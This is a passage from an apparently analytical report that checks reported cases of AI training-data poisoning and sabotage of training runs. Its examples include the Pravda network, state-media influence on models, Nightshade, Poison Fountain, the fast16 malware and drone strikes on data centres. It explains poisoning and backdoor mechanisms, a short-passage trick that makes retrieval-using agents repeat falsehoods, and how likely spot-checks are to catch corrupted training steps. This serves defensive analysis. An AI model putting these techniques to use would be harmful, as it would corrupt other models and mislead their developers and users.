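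Cost is a weaker objection, at least for text. At about four bytes per token, the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining would take up roughly 24 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. It is harder to ensure that all data goes through the log before it reaches a training run, including examples that other models generate during training. Forethought thinks companies will probably manage this before the most dangerous attacks become possible, partly because AI could speed up the engineering. If such attacks come within the next few years, companies may have to rely on audits that still miss many planted behaviours.

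## Weighing the poisoning campaigns reported so far

Almost all the evidence about what poisoning does to a model comes from experiments. News reports often claim that it is already happening outside the laboratory, and an analyst can check such a claim by asking four questions:

- Intent. Did somebody place the material in order to change what models learn?
- Entry. Did a developer train a model on it?
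- Change. Does that model behave differently from one that never saw the material?
- Cause. Did the change come from training and not from retrieval?

Many reports answer only one of these questions and assume the answers to the rest. Timing can often settle the cause. In 2026 a journalist published a web page, all of it invented, that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, and leading chatbots were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. The chatbots almost certainly looked the page up, because a developer needs far more than a day to crawl the web, filter the text, train a model and release it. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* nevertheless presents the case as an example of training-data poisoning.

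### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages and write nothing of their own. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 and counted more than 190 sites, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) gives a later count of 150, including about 40 Russian-language sites with domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 a day.

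Hardly anyone seems to read the network's sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. This is the main reason to think the operators are writing for machines, a tactic that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, named "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the group wrote only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots. The operators might also want to rank higher in search engines, or to impress whoever pays them with the number of articles. They probably intend to influence chatbots, but the evidence is circumstantial.

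NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the best-known audit in March 2025. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, including that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump and that President Zelenskyy had banned Trump's social network. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, gave no real answer in 18.22% and debunked it in the rest.

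Other researchers reported a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a Harvard journal on misinformation. In April 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot.

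The choice of prompts probably explains part of the gap between 33% and 5%. The later study used five of NewsGuard's prompts, five new ones about obscure details found only in Pravda stories, and three about claims the press had widely debunked. It also accuses NewsGuard of withholding its full list of prompts, choosing obscure ones to get around safety filters, and counting answers that repeated a claim only to flag it as disinformation. In November 2025, the Australian university UTS (2025) published an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's stories as false. By then the companies may have changed their products in response to the publicity.

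All 34 Pravda links appeared in answers to the NewsGuard prompts (14) or the obscure prompts (20). The study concludes that chatbots repeat Pravda because of "data voids", subjects on which reputable sources have published little, and that grooming would have produced such links across all kinds of prompts. That last claim is doubtful, because planted falsehoods also take hold most easily on subjects with few true documents. The study acknowledges that people can create data voids deliberately. Its results show that the network has little influence on widely reported subjects, but they can't establish whether the links resulted from deliberate grooming or an accidental gap in coverage.

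Neither audit tested what the chatbots had learned in training. The four chatbots in the later study could all search the web, and NewsGuard released only combined figures for its ten, so outsiders cannot separate the results of those that searched from the results of those that did not. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, but Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes those words under a headline about training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* also cites NewsGuard, then assumes that developers train on the network's articles. The same caution applies to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), since a chatbot that cites a page has usually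 retrieved it while answering.

The best evidence about entry into training data comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from the network's English-language site and found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A single release of Common Crawl has about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up only 0.002% of it. They might still matter on a subject that few other people write about. We don't know how many would reach a model. If they passed the Dolma 3 filters at the rate Graf and colleagues measured for ordinary pages with comments, about one in eighteen, some 2,200 would get through.

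DFRLab then looked for signs that a model had trained on such material. It used the base version, without post-training, of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. The researchers supplied the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model could complete it. They could not test Pravda this way, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network wrote most of its articles later. They tried older material instead:

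| Material | What Common Crawl held | Whether the model could complete it |
|---|---|---|
| A January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies | Almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site run by the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Glassbridge, a network of websites run by Chinese public-relations firms | Pages without their article text, which loads only in a browser | No |
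| A press release from China's state broadcaster, carried by Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Almost word for word |

Meta therefore almost certainly trained on the RT article, or on another site's copy of it. The failure with Doppelgänger is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it as a sign that not all the pages made it from the crawl into Meta's training data. But models memorise only a small part of what they train on, and they memorise repeated texts best, so the model may have trained on many of those pages without memorising any word for word. The test is some evidence of whether a text entered the training data, but very little evidence of whether it changed the model's answers, because a model that can finish an RT article from its first line may still answer accurately when asked about the laboratories.

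DFRLab claims more than its evidence shows when it writes that the network's pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers. It cites the 250-document experiment, which did not test whether a model would adopt a political claim. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of an open model, one with the archived Pravda pages and one without, and questioning both with no search tool.

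Some developers have acted without waiting for proof. The developers of *TildeOpen LLM*, a multilingual model, added a filter to remove state propaganda from Russian-language text, and cited the Pravda network as a reason. They believe they are the first to do this. If the network's operators did aim at training data, such filters may be the main result of their efforts so far.

### State media in training data

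The evidence that propaganda changes models is much stronger for ordinary state media than for Pravda. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies, most of them about China. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl, for long passages that also appeared in these articles.

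About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Because other people had copied the text around the web, only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and blocking official domains would miss most of them.

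Commercial companies do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it by giving several OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

To test whether such text changes a model, they continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: articles that followed government scripts, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on matching topics and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web text. They then gave each model English post-training. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original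 model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two sets also shifted answers in that direction, but less. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was not an autocracy, while a model trained on the same amount of ordinary web text still answered that it was.

This experiment shows both that the model changed and that the propaganda caused the change, since the researchers controlled the training and compared the results. The setup somewhat favoured the propaganda, because Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before, so the articles had few others to compete with, and they came late in training. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was.

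The researchers could not repeat this with commercial models, so they compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine raters, who did not know which answer was which, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Questions from real users showed the same gap. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly within their borders, the models' answers in that language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. According to Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, a newer audit of 38 countries found the same pattern in GPT-5.5.

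A difference between languages could have other causes. People who write in Chinese may think better of their government than people who write in English, and companies may tune their models differently for each language. Censorship also deletes criticism before crawlers can save it, which biases the training data in the same direction as propaganda. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that the influence of state media best explains the results of all six. That seems right, although the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown.

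The case probably lacks the intent that this report's definition of data poisoning requires, though. Governments wrote this material to persuade people, and Waight and colleagues believe that its influence on models has so far been unintentional. A government that wanted to poison models might still learn from it that an existing press, publishing for free and in volume, can do what the Pravda network is trying to do.

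How much of a corpus state media can fill depends heavily on the language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, traced 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, another open corpus. They found that outlets under government control supplied 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but all state media together fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period. Controlled outlets therefore went from about 0.14% of the English corpus to 0.18%. Much of the late rise occurred because independent broadcasters such as the BBC began to block crawlers. (Li and colleagues applied 2025 ratings of government control to every year. With 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%.)

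Smaller languages are far more exposed. State media make up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and 58.5% of those come from government-controlled outlets, which therefore supply about a tenth of all the Uyghur text. In Belarusian the figure is nearly 5%. Li and colleagues also showed that a country's state media can shift a model's answers about disputed territory towards that country's claims, but their model retrieved the articles when it answered, so the experiment doesn't show what training on them would do.

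### Poisoning as protest

Protesters usually announce what they want, so intent is easy to establish. The other three questions are harder.

Nightshade is a free program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024 for artists who do not want AI companies to train on their work. It makes small changes to a picture before the artist puts it online. Suppose the picture is a painting of a dog. The program chooses the change δ to minimise:

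‖F(painting + δ) − F(picture of a cat)‖, while keeping δ too small for people to notice

F is an image encoder, software that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. People still see a dog in the altered picture, but its numbers now resemble those of a cat. An image generator that trains on enough of these pictures with captions that mention a dog starts to draw cats when someone asks for dogs. In the researchers' own tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt one subject in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used generator. So few are enough because even a large collection has relatively few pictures of any one thing.

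Those tests show that poisoning changed the models the researchers poisoned themselves, but not that artists' use of Nightshade has made a commercial generator worse. Developers can also counter Nightshade by training on pictures collected before 2024 or by using a detector. LightShed, which another group of researchers presented in 2025, recognises Nightshade's changes and removes much of them. An artist cannot update a protected picture once a developer has downloaded it, so each new detector also works on all the old pictures.

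Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, has a larger aim. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The organisers consider machine intelligence a threat to the human species, and one of them told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies. They ask website owners to hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs.

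Landymore noted at the launch that nobody knew how many sites would join or how easily companies would filter out the code, and nobody has yet published a measurement of any effect on a model. The experiments on general degradation suggest that the project would need to poison a very large share of the training data, although none of them tested plausible code with subtle mistakes. The project might also harm developers it isn't aimed at. DFRLab points out that smaller developers and makers of open models rely more on public crawls and filter them less thoroughly, while the companies that worry the organisers have the most resources for screening.

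Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, has proposed deliberately corrupting training data to prevent superintelligence. The same objection applies to his proposal, called "Mess AI". Developers could fall back on older crawls or on data they buy or generate. Poison that did work might make a model less reliable without reducing its dangerous capabilities, which is a poor result for someone worried about safety. Because "Mess AI" is only a proposal, there is no poisoned model to examine.

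A third kind of protest has had a visible effect, but probably not through training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit forum for feeding AI false stories gained 46,000 followers between January and August. Its members once got the AI summary in DuckDuckGo, a search engine, to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Krytyka Polityczna's *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem* adds that DuckDuckGo relies on models from other companies, including Google and OpenAI. If one of those companies had trained a model on the story and the model had learned it, the story should have appeared in other products too. A simpler explanation is that DuckDuckGo's AI summarized search results that included the forum.

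Krytyka Polityczna also describes research at Cornell University by Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov. They found that a passage of about 13 words, worded much like the user's query, can make an AI agent consistently repeat a false claim. Text from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia appeared in answers to about half of the queries they studied. Somebody who wants a quick, visible result therefore has little reason to try poisoning a training corpus, which is much harder.

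### Corrupting outputs to stop a rival from copying a model

A company can copy some of a competitor's abilities by training its own model on answers from the competitor's model, which is known as distillation. The competitor could respond by altering those answers so that they remain useful to customers but teach another model badly. In 2025, researchers proposed a way to do this called antidistillation sampling, which slightly changes the model's choice of words to favour those estimated to do the most harm to a model trained on them. In their tests, the copies learned less while the original stayed nearly as accurate.

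This kind of poisoning avoids many of the difficulties of attacking through the web. The copier collects the poisoned text itself, and that text may make up most of the data in a late stage of its training. But a published method is not evidence that a company uses it. An analyst would need to show that a particular company altered its answers for this purpose, that a rival trained on them, and that the rival's model performed worse as a result. The rival would probably not help, because it would have to admit to the copying.

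### The cases compared

| Case | Intent | Entry into training data | Change in a model | Caused by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Likely, on circumstantial evidence | Pages in Common Crawl; use by a developer not shown | Chatbots repeat its claims, at disputed rates | Not shown; retrieval likely |
| Chinese state media | Aimed at people, probably not at models | Yes in open corpora; very likely in commercial ones | Yes | Yes in the Llama 2 experiment; probable in commercial models |
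| Nightshade | Yes | Yes in experiments | Yes in experiments | Yes in experiments |
| Poison Fountain | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Reddit forum | Yes | Not shown | A search summary repeated a false story | Probably not |
| Mess AI | A proposal only | No | No | No |
| Outputs altered against copying | Yes, by design | Yes in experiments | Yes in experiments | Yes in experiments |

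None of these is a confirmed attack that has harmed a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. State media come closest, since they have probably changed the answers of leading commercial models, though apparently without anyone intending it. The lack of a confirmed case is better evidence against some attacks than others. Users would probably notice if a leading model got worse overall, but one could already contain a backdoor, or a falsehood about an obscure subject, without anyone knowing except those behind it.

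## Assessing sabotage of computers and training runs

A saboteur could set back an AI project without touching its data, by changing the training code, corrupting the calculations, tampering with the chips, cutting the power or attacking the building. The damage to a training run depends largely on how soon the developer notices.

### Why silent corruption costs more than a crash

After a crash, the training software resumes from the latest checkpoint. The work lost is roughly:

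after a crash: time since the last checkpoint + time to restart

after silent corruption: time since the corruption began + time to find the cause + time to restart

With hourly checkpoints, a crash wastes at most an hour of work, and half an hour on average, plus the restart. But if a fault starts to corrupt the weights on 1 March and the developer finds it on 15 March, all 336 checkpoints saved in between contain the damage. If the damage is serious, the developer must go back to 1 March and repeat two weeks of work. That is about 30% of the 47 days that Olmo 3's pretraining and its two follow-on stages took.

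The developer also needs to have kept a checkpoint from before the fault. A full checkpoint typically takes about 12 bytes per parameter, because it includes both the weights and running averages that the training software needs. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that is 384 gigabytes per checkpoint, or about 129 terabytes for two weeks of hourly checkpoints. Keeping one a day would take 5.4 terabytes and add at most a day to the training time lost.

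Crashes are routine on large clusters, so one more would hardly matter. When Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. To waste a third of a run, a saboteur would have to cause about an hour's loss every three hours, and the developer would soon investigate.

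### An insider who changes the training code

The best-known insider case in AI comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Wang and Jin describe an internal memo of 5 November 2024 alleging that an intern had deliberately tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. According to MARKETING-INTERACTIVE, the company told staff that he had attacked the training jobs of his own team's research project, wasting resources.

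ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* reports that a Beijing court accepted the case. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) says that suing an intern is unusual in China, especially for so much.

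In TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance says the tampering interfered with one research project in its commercial technology team and did not affect official projects or other business. Rumours put the losses much higher, but Firstpost reports that ByteDance denied those involving thousands of GPUs, the processors most developers use for training. Outsiders cannot check either version, and ByteDance had reason to play down the damage in public but claim a high figure in court. The 8 million yuan is the amount it asked for, and the court did not rule on the facts by accepting the case.

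The ByteDance intern accused of tampering with training apparently needed only ordinary access. The tampering allegedly spanned two months, so it may have gone on for weeks before anyone stopped it. Once ByteDance suspected sabotage, though, it identified a culprit fairly quickly. Companies usually log who changes code, although a careful insider might hide their identity by using a colleague's account.

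The direct harm ends when the team restores the old code and repeats the affected experiments. Wrong conclusions may last longer, because a team that doesn't know about the tampering might abandon a good idea after a sabotaged test. A developer can require a second person to approve code changes, as with changes to the corpus, and regularly rerun a small reference job with a known result.

### Malware that corrupts a process or a calculation

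Stuxnet is the established case of covert technical sabotage. According to Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the United States and Israel created the virus to damage the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. They registered internet domains for it in November 2005 and tested it in the United States in early 2006. A Dutch agent installed it on machines in Iran in 2007. It raised the pressure inside the centrifuges and made them spin out of control, while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

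The damage was gradual, so engineers could not easily pinpoint the cause, and Stuxnet stayed hidden for three years. It was discovered in 2010, after it had spread beyond the enrichment plant and crashed other machines. Van Dine writes in *After Stuxnet* that many observers took the discovery for the start of an age of cyber war. The harm continued after the discovery, because Iranian engineers now had reason to suspect sabotage behind every ordinary fault.

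A program called fast16, which became public in April 2026, is closer to an attack on a training run than Stuxnet is, because it corrupted calculations rather than damaging machinery. The first analysis, SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), found that programmers had built fast16's parts between June and August 2005. When a computer loaded certain engineering software, fast16 changed some of the software's instructions as they moved from disk to memory, which made the results wrong. It also copied itself to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine would probably get the same wrong answer.

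SentinelOne could only guess which programs fast16 targeted. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two of them, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. The malware left most simulations unchanged. When simulated explosives compressed a material to a density that uranium reaches only inside an implosion device, it gradually reduced the calculated pressure, in one version towards 1% of the true value. Its developers had tailored it to up to ten builds of the software, which suggests that they followed their victims' updates for years.

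It is clear that fast16 was built to corrupt precise calculations, but less clear what it achieved. Zetter Zero Day reports that it made successful simulations look like failures, so that engineers would waste time on a problem that didn't exist. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear programmes, thinks engineers would not have noticed a reduction of 1% to 5%. Symantec is more cautious and says an expert might have spotted inconsistencies. In its own test, the altered simulation showed more compression than the correct one. One clue that fast16 did cause trouble is that its developers added support for an older build after a newer one, perhaps because frustrated users had gone back to it.

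The target was probably Iran. Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs* reprints an analysis from Albright's institute that calls Iran a credible target, though Albright does not rule out North Korea or Syria. A leaked US National Security Agency tool contains the name fast16, which suggests that the United States or an ally wrote the malware, but nobody has confirmed this.

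Accounts of fast16's age also differ. SentinelOne says that it predates Stuxnet by at least five years, which is true only if one counts from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Symantec dates it to about two years before Stuxnet's first activity, and Zetter Zero Day argues that the two were in development at the same time.

Malware like this would be harder to use against an AI company, because an AI developer can test each checkpoint on benchmarks, while engineers who simulate a nuclear explosion can't easily check the answer against a real one. An attacker might do better to target small experiments. If malware made every promising method look slightly worse, a company might choose a poor design for its next large model and never suspect the computers. Repeating a few important experiments on an isolated machine with freshly installed software would guard against this.

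Writers on sabotage often mention an earlier, disputed case. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote in a 2004 memoir that the CIA had let the Soviet Union steal doctored control software, which then caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. A retired KGB officer from the region denied it, and no independent evidence has confirmed it, so the case is not proof that such sabotage works.

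### Faulty and tampered chips

Chips sometimes produce wrong results without sabotage. When no error message appears, engineers call this silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) explains that some hardware faults halt a run, but a silent one lets training continue from corrupted values. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most cases in large training runs to defects that appear only under certain conditions or after long use. A chip can therefore pass its tests on delivery and start making errors months later.

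The effect of flipping a bit in a number depends partly on which bit it is. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) examined this among other factors by simulating faults. If the highest exponent bit flips in the number 0.5, stored in the common 32-bit format, the number becomes about 1.7 × 10^38, which would probably disrupt training at once. If the last bit flips, the number changes by about 0.00001%, which is too little to notice or matter.

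However, the largest error is not always the most harmful. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that some errors fade as training proceeds, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. A simplified calculation shows why the direction of the errors matters. Suppose a fault adds an error of size e to a weight at every step:

typical total after n steps, if the direction is random: e × √n

total after n steps, if the direction is always the same: e × n

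If each training step adds an error of size e, then after 10,000 steps random errors add up to about 100e and consistent ones to 10,000e. Real training would correct some of the accumulated error, because later steps respond to the model's mistakes. A saboteur would still want consistent errors, which fast16 produced.

Silent corruption seems to be uncommon. Meta traced only six of its 419 interruptions to it, though that figure leaves out any corruption that Meta missed. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* found that a faulty chip could get individual values wrong by large factors, but that wrong values were generally rare. Rare errors are hard to catch. A developer could run every calculation twice on different chips, but that would roughly double the cost. Rechecking a random 1% of steps is far cheaper:

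P(fault found within n steps) = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × f)^n

Here f is the share of steps that the fault affects, and the formula assumes that rechecking an affected step always reveals the error. If the fault affects every step, the developer has a 95% chance of finding it within about 300 steps, or half an hour at six seconds a step. If it affects one step in 1,000, reaching the same chance takes about 300,000 steps, or three weeks.

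Newer methods try to limit the damage as well as detect it. The method in *TrainSDC* kept results close to those of fault-free training when faults were sparse. It also kept training stable when faults were frequent enough to make an unprotected run diverge.

All these studies concern accidents or simulated faults. There seems to be no confirmed public case of anyone tampering with chips to corrupt AI training. An attacker would need access to the design, the factory or the delivery route, and the victim might never be able to tell a tampered chip from a defective one. The pattern of errors would offer a clue, because a random defect usually affects one machine. If many machines make the same mistake, the developer should suspect the chip's design, a bad batch or the software, though any of these could still be an honest error.

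### Loss of power or cooling

Training stops at once without power, and chips slow down or shut off within minutes without cooling. The developer loses the time the outage lasts and the work done since the last checkpoint, so a three-day power cut that starts an hour after a checkpoint delays training by about three days and an hour. The harm lasts longer if the outage damages equipment that is hard to replace.

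An attacker without access to the model or its code could still attack the electricity grid, equipment on the site, or the computers that control the building. Large data centres have backup power, so cutting one line may have no effect. Power and cooling also fail for ordinary reasons, so it can be hard to identify the attacker or even to show that there was an attack. In the clearest recent case, the power loss was a side effect of a military attack.

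### Drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, and Iran responded with drones and missiles across the Gulf. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports the first confirmed damage. Drones directly struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage.

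AWS divides each region into zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that one accident should not disable them all. Despite this precaution, Goel (2026) reports in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* that the strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates. EnterpriseAM (2026) adds in *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* that a second site in Bahrain was damaged in April.

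Early reports made the damage look manageable. In the first week, AP described the disruption as localised and limited, and AWS said that recovery in the Emirates was making progress. The position six months later was much worse:

- More than 130 services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and AWS had restored only five at each, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.
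- AWS announced on 15 September that it could not restore data stored only in one of the Emirati zones, as Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports.
- AWS had given no date for a full recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

In late October, more than seven months after the first strikes, EnterpriseAM reported that Amazon was still replacing the damaged equipment in the Emirates. In Bahrain, AWS had run out of ways to recover data that customers had not moved in time, and it planned its next update for early 2027. The full recovery time is unknown.

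These cloud facilities ran banking apps and business software, so the case shows how long repairs can take but not how a strike would affect a large training run. AI data centres are usually much bigger, which makes them easier to hit. AP points out that guards and fences keep out intruders but do not stop missiles. Officials in the Emirates have discussed building underground or placing drone defences nearby.

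For a developer, the lost data matters as much as the damaged buildings. Hourly checkpoints are useless if they are destroyed with the cluster, so at least one recent copy should be kept in another region. The developer also needs another cluster on which to resume training. If finding one takes three months, the strike delays the run by three months, even if the last checkpoint was only an hour old.

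The attacker was soon clear. AWS at first said only that objects had hit a building, but within two days it called them drones. In late March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might target, including US technology firms.

### How the methods compare with data poisoning

The entries for tampered chips and for power and cooling are judgements, because there are few or no documented attacks to go on.

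| Method | Access needed | How soon the victim notices | How long the harm lasts | How easily the victim identifies the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | For pretraining, the ability to publish on the web; for later stages, a way to supply or alter data | Quickly if the whole model gets worse; perhaps never for a backdoor | Until the developer repairs or retrains the model | Hard for web text; easier for a contractor if records are good |
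| Insider who changes code | Permission to change code or training jobs | Probably days to weeks | Until the team restores the code and repeats the work | Often easy, from logs |
| Malware that corrupts calculations | A way into the internal network and detailed knowledge of the software | Possibly years | Until removal and repeated work; distrust may last longer | Hard; nobody has confirmed who wrote fast16 |
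| Tampered chips | The design, factory or delivery route | From minutes to never | Until the developer replaces the chips and resumes from a clean checkpoint | Very hard; tampering resembles a defect |
| Loss of power or cooling | The grid, the site or its control systems | Seconds to minutes | Usually hours or days | Varies; an accident may look the same |
| Physical attack | Weapons within range, or people on the site | At once | Months or longer | Usually easy when a state attacks openly |

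An outsider can poison web text without access to a company's systems, supply chain or buildings. Power grid and drone attacks don't require that access either, but the victim usually notices them at once, whereas a backdoor may stay hidden. However, the poisoner cannot choose when the poison takes effect, and may harm companies other than the intended victim. Malware on a rival's own network can target one project, as fast16 targeted one kind of simulation. That precision took rare expertise and probably years of intelligence about the victim, so few attackers other than states could manage it.

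## Estimating the economic damage

To estimate the cost of an attack, an analyst has to trace how a corrupted model could lose someone money. Other kinds of sabotage and software failure have caused some losses of this kind, but most are still conjecture for data poisoning.

### How a corrupted model could cost money

The most direct loss is a wasted training run. Repeating a full run because of poisoned pretraining data would cost $2.75 million for Olmo 3 and far more for a leading commercial model. None of the reported poisoning campaigns forced a developer to repeat a run. In the nearest case, ByteDance sued an intern for 8 million yuan, but the alleged tampering was with code, not data.

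A developer might also have to delay or withdraw a product. Microsoft withdrew one in a case that at least resembles data poisoning. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and designed to learn from its conversations. Users coordinated to send it racist and inflammatory messages. Within 16 hours and about 96,000 tweets, Tay was denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft shut it down and apologised. Microsoft never explained the weakness the users had exploited, so outsiders can't tell how much of this behaviour Tay had learned.

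A poisoned coding assistant could put security flaws into the software of many firms. Even after the model was replaced, each firm would still have to find and correct the flawed code it had already shipped. In experiments, poisoned models have written insecure code and run an attacker's command, so the mechanism is plausible, but the losses to customers are conjecture.

Poisoning might also lead to bad decisions in finance or supply chains. For example, a retailer whose model forecasts too much demand will buy stock that it can't sell. This is conjecture too, and poisoning web data often wouldn't work, because models that forecast sales or detect fraud usually train on a firm's own records. An attacker would need to be an insider, a supplier, or a customer with enough transactions to distort the data.

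Lost trust may be the easiest harm to cause, because it doesn't require a working attack. Somebody could falsely claim to have put a backdoor in a model. The developer could not disprove the claim, since no test rules out every backdoor, and it might have to pay for a long investigation while customers left. There is no documented case of this.

The loss also depends on whose losses the analyst counts. When customers move to a competitor, the competitor gains much of what the victim loses. That would suit a rival firm, but a hostile state would achieve little if both companies were in the same country.

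### The INSS memorandum

Hershkovitz wrote *Data Poisoning Primer* for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), an Israeli research institute. It has an April 2026 date and went online in July. It makes broad claims about three areas:

- Finance. Poisoned models could misjudge borrowers, let illegal payments through, understate risks, or trade in patterns from which the attacker profits. A hostile state could use them to put banks under strain at a politically sensitive moment.
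- Government. Models could make mistakes in visa screening, benefit payments and emergency response. Several agencies could make the same mistakes if they had all built on one poisoned model.
- Infrastructure. A bad forecast could leave a power grid short of electricity in a heat wave. Poisoned models could also cause bottlenecks in ports or let faulty parts through inspection.

Hershkovitz supports these scenarios with research on possible attacks, but describes no poisoning incident at a bank, power grid or government agency and gives no figure for losses.

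The memorandum relies mainly on four cases, which it introduces as real-world incidents. Only two of them, Tay and the Pravda network, involved people trying to manipulate information outside a research project. The Wikipedia and LAION case comes from research by Carlini and colleagues, who did not poison any data. The fourth is a 2018 experiment in which researchers corrupted the training data of a simple model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Hershkovitz also writes that the Pravda network "successfully poisons AI training data", which is a stronger claim than the evidence discussed earlier supports.

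Hershkovitz reports that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to state-aligned contractors and companies, but the works cited for this appear to be experiments, surveys and a law article. Hershkovitz also cites the 250-document experiment as evidence that a few hundred samples can meaningfully alter a model's behaviour. But that experiment planted a backdoor that made language models output gibberish, and we can infer little from it about a credit-scoring model trained on loan records.

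Hershkovitz argues that financial poisoning "does not resemble a hack; it resembles a shift in economic conditions". If so, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, though it is not evidence that they are common. But lenders compare their models' predictions with what borrowers later repay, and a badly corrupted credit model would eventually cause an unexpected number of defaults, though perhaps only after a year or more.

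### What financial regulators have said

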